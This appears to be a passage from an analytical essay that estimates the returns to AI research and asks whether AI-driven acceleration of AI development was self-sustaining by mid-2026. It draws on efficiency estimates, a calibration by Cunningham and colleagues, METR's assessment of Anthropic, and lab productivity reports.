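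| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Middle estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers, and the data for those are thin. Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

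The estimate of *r* depends as much on the choice of input as on the method. When a field is new, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of people doing related work, because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose efficiency triples every year. Then *r* is 1 if we count specialists, whose number also triples, but 2.7 if we count a wider community that grows by half each year. Researchers may also move into a field because it is going well, in which case progress partly causes the growth in input.

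Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but other modelers still need a number to use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default return of 1.25 for software, citing their survey. It allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in one of the exponents behind that value.

At Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from the same figure for computer vision and looked for evidence closer to today's AI. They cited a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI that suggested a value at least as high for language models. For algorithms of all kinds, they compared a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an *r* of 4, an estimate they say should be treated with great caution.

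They then adjusted *r* upward twice. Figures for training efficiency leave out improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds, and including these might double *r*. Counting new abilities as well as cheaper versions of old ones might double it again. Their best guess was therefore between 1 and 4. But these gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, so they reduced the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where it stopped growing.

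That range covers almost every outcome people argue about. With λ at 0.7 and efficiency initially growing by 100 per cent a year, a system doing all its own research would take 181 years to become 1,024 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5, but only 2.6 years if *r* is 2. The adjustments that produced the range are also judgements rather than measurements, so the range isn't a statistical margin of error.

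### A calibration for 2026

An estimate of *r* is enough only if we also know how much research a more capable AI system does. Cunningham and colleagues treat that as a separate unknown. Their calibration, published in September 2026, multiplies three elasticities: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They had values for the first and third, so they worked out how large the second would have to be.

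1. **The return to research.** They use an estimate that the algorithms for pretraining become three times as efficient each year. The staff of leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return of 1.
2. **Capability from efficiency.** They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models, they find that 1 per cent more training compute goes with a gain of 0.065 points, which is an elasticity of 6.5 if capability is the exponential of the index. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points.
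3. **The threshold.** The missing elasticity has to be above 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15.

With a return of 1, research effort must double every time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. A doubling of efficiency makes AI systems 4.5 points more capable on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously.

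Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models that are one point apart. Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

No one has measured how much each extra point raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent multiply productivity by about four, so the estimate is 9 per cent per point. Since this is below the 15 per cent threshold, they conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself.

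The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is also labour's weight in research, making people four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point.

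The effect per point could also have increased recently, which the average over 16 points would not show. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times. The later points would then be worth 14 per cent each, almost enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

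### How easily the verdict changes

The 15 per cent threshold depends on efficiency and research input growing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of algorithmic progress, which give very different thresholds when put into the same calculation. The last row also uses a different growth rate for research input.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research input | Return to research | Research effort needed per index point |
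|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 3-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all algorithms) | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all algorithms) | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10-fold (all algorithms) | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research input still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The estimated 9 per cent is then above the threshold, so the same method leads to the opposite conclusion. The conclusion changes when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year.

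Both verdicts are uncertain because the two growth rates may not describe the same period. The tenfold estimate dates from February 2026, while the staff figures cover the years up to 2025. Research input has probably grown faster since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they didn't know how much of total spending went to running these systems. If this compute and other inputs raised the growth of research effort to fivefold a year, the threshold would go back up to 11 per cent, which is again above the estimate.

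The two growth rates also have to cover the same activities. The threefold figure covers pretraining, while the tenfold figure covers everything that improves a model without more compute. Some of that improvement may come from data that laboratories paid for, in which case the research input should include that spending. The figure of 6.5 needs a similar check, because it describes how more compute affects the index, and better algorithms may affect it differently. All recent estimates of efficiency are uncertain because outsiders have little information about how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024.

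The least certain number is still the effect on research effort. A good test would give some researchers the newest model and others the one before it, then compare how much their teams achieve. Without such a test, the estimate depends on what staff believe about their own productivity. If Claude had made them twice as productive rather than four times, each point would be worth about 4 per cent, which is below every threshold in the table. Concluding that the loop was above the threshold therefore requires both the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and a self-report that the people using it consider inflated. Based on this calculation, I think the loop was slightly more likely to be below the threshold than above it in mid-2026.

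### What the laboratories report

Companies publish several figures that seem more directly relevant to the question. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company put the share at under 1 per cent in February and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. It has also reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

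Neither figure measures the speed of research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or close to zero if experiments limit progress. The number of lines of code measures activity and may rise without a matching rise in useful results.

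METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR examined scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, including those of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

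Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is also very uncertain. Most of this help came from AI systems assisting people rather than working alone.

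A speed-up of 1.9 in total progress implies a larger one in software. If software accounted for half of the earlier progress, and the contribution of compute stayed the same, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. That is still far below the estimates of staff using the most capable internal model, who said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Some of the gap may come from the model being too new to have affected the scores, and some from work that AI doesn't speed up, while the rest is probably exaggeration.

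The measured speed-up is also open to doubt. METR said that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on which models we count. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. Including the later internal models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

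Outsiders can't check most of this. METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

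Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past scores and compared how well they predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single good idea can speed up progress like this however strong or weak the feedback loop is.

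Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

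That threshold is about how fast progress is, but acceleration sustains itself only if the pace keeps rising without more staff or computers. A company could meet the threshold and then slow down, as in the earlier example of a tenfold jump in research effort with *p* at 1/2. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is explicitly for the case in which acceleration compounds.

The staff polls give one hint about whether it does. The 12-fold gain that staff reported was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Doubling research effort meets the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model is less than 4.5 index points ahead. If people account for only a third of research effort, the gap has to be less than 1.5 points. The change in productivity between successive models is therefore more useful than the headline figure of 12, although it depends just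 as much on self-reports.

### Steady progress and growing inputs

Improving AI could be getting harder even if the rate of improvement is steady, because the inputs to AI research have been growing very quickly and the steadiness may depend on that growth. Suppose that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so *r* is 1, and that λ and β are both 0.7. Efficiency has been doubling every seven and a half months, but if research effort stops growing, the next three doublings take about 10, 16 and 26 months.

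It would be the opposite error to assume from the growing inputs that AI can't replace them. If AI systems take over the research and their labour doubles with each doubling of efficiency, progress in this example continues at its old rate. We can estimate the return from the past record, but we also need to know what will supply the research effort in future.

Even a good estimate of *r* isn't enough to predict how fast an acceleration would be, because that also depends on λ. When efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, we can estimate λ/β from their growth rates, but not λ or β separately. If *r* is 1.4 and efficiency initially grows by 100 per cent a year, a 1,024-fold gain takes 3 years with λ at 1 and 5.7 years with λ at 0.2.

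### Software gains that needed more computers

Most estimates for software count researchers but not the computers they used. Suppose progress depends on research labour and computing power for experiments, each with an exponent of 0.35, and β is 0.5. If both inputs grow at the same rate, efficiency grows 1.4 times as fast as either. Someone who counts only the researchers gets an *r* of 1.4 and predicts that automated research would accelerate. But if AI multiplies the labour while the stock of computers stays fixed, the relevant return is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7, and progress slows down.

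Counting compute as an input, as Cunningham and colleagues do, avoids that mistake, but past gains may still have depended on larger and larger training runs. Forethought suggests that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale. The faster progress measured for the largest models is consistent with this. With a fixed stock of computers, researchers would have no new scale to move to, and returns could fall much more steeply than in the past.

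### Measuring one part of the curve

A measured value of *r* is an average over a past period, and *r* may fall later, as it does in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Suppose *r* is now 1.4 and drops by 0.1 with each doubling of efficiency. It reaches 1 after four doublings, so acceleration ends after a 16-fold gain. If it drops by only 0.01 each time, it reaches 1 after 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold gain.

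The existing data can't distinguish these cases. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 13 times in the decade that Erdil and colleagues studied, but they had only a single average for the whole decade, which can't show whether *r* was falling. The effect of capability on research effort may also change, rising as AI takes on more tasks or falling if people or computers become the bottleneck.

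Evolution and chess cover other ranges, but they don't fill this gap. Natural selection never used the intelligence it produced to design better brains, so we can learn little from its speed about a process that does. Stockfish gives a much better measurement, but a stronger Stockfish only plays better chess. People still have to write the next version, and the return on their work in one narrow program could be quite different from the return on research into general AI systems.
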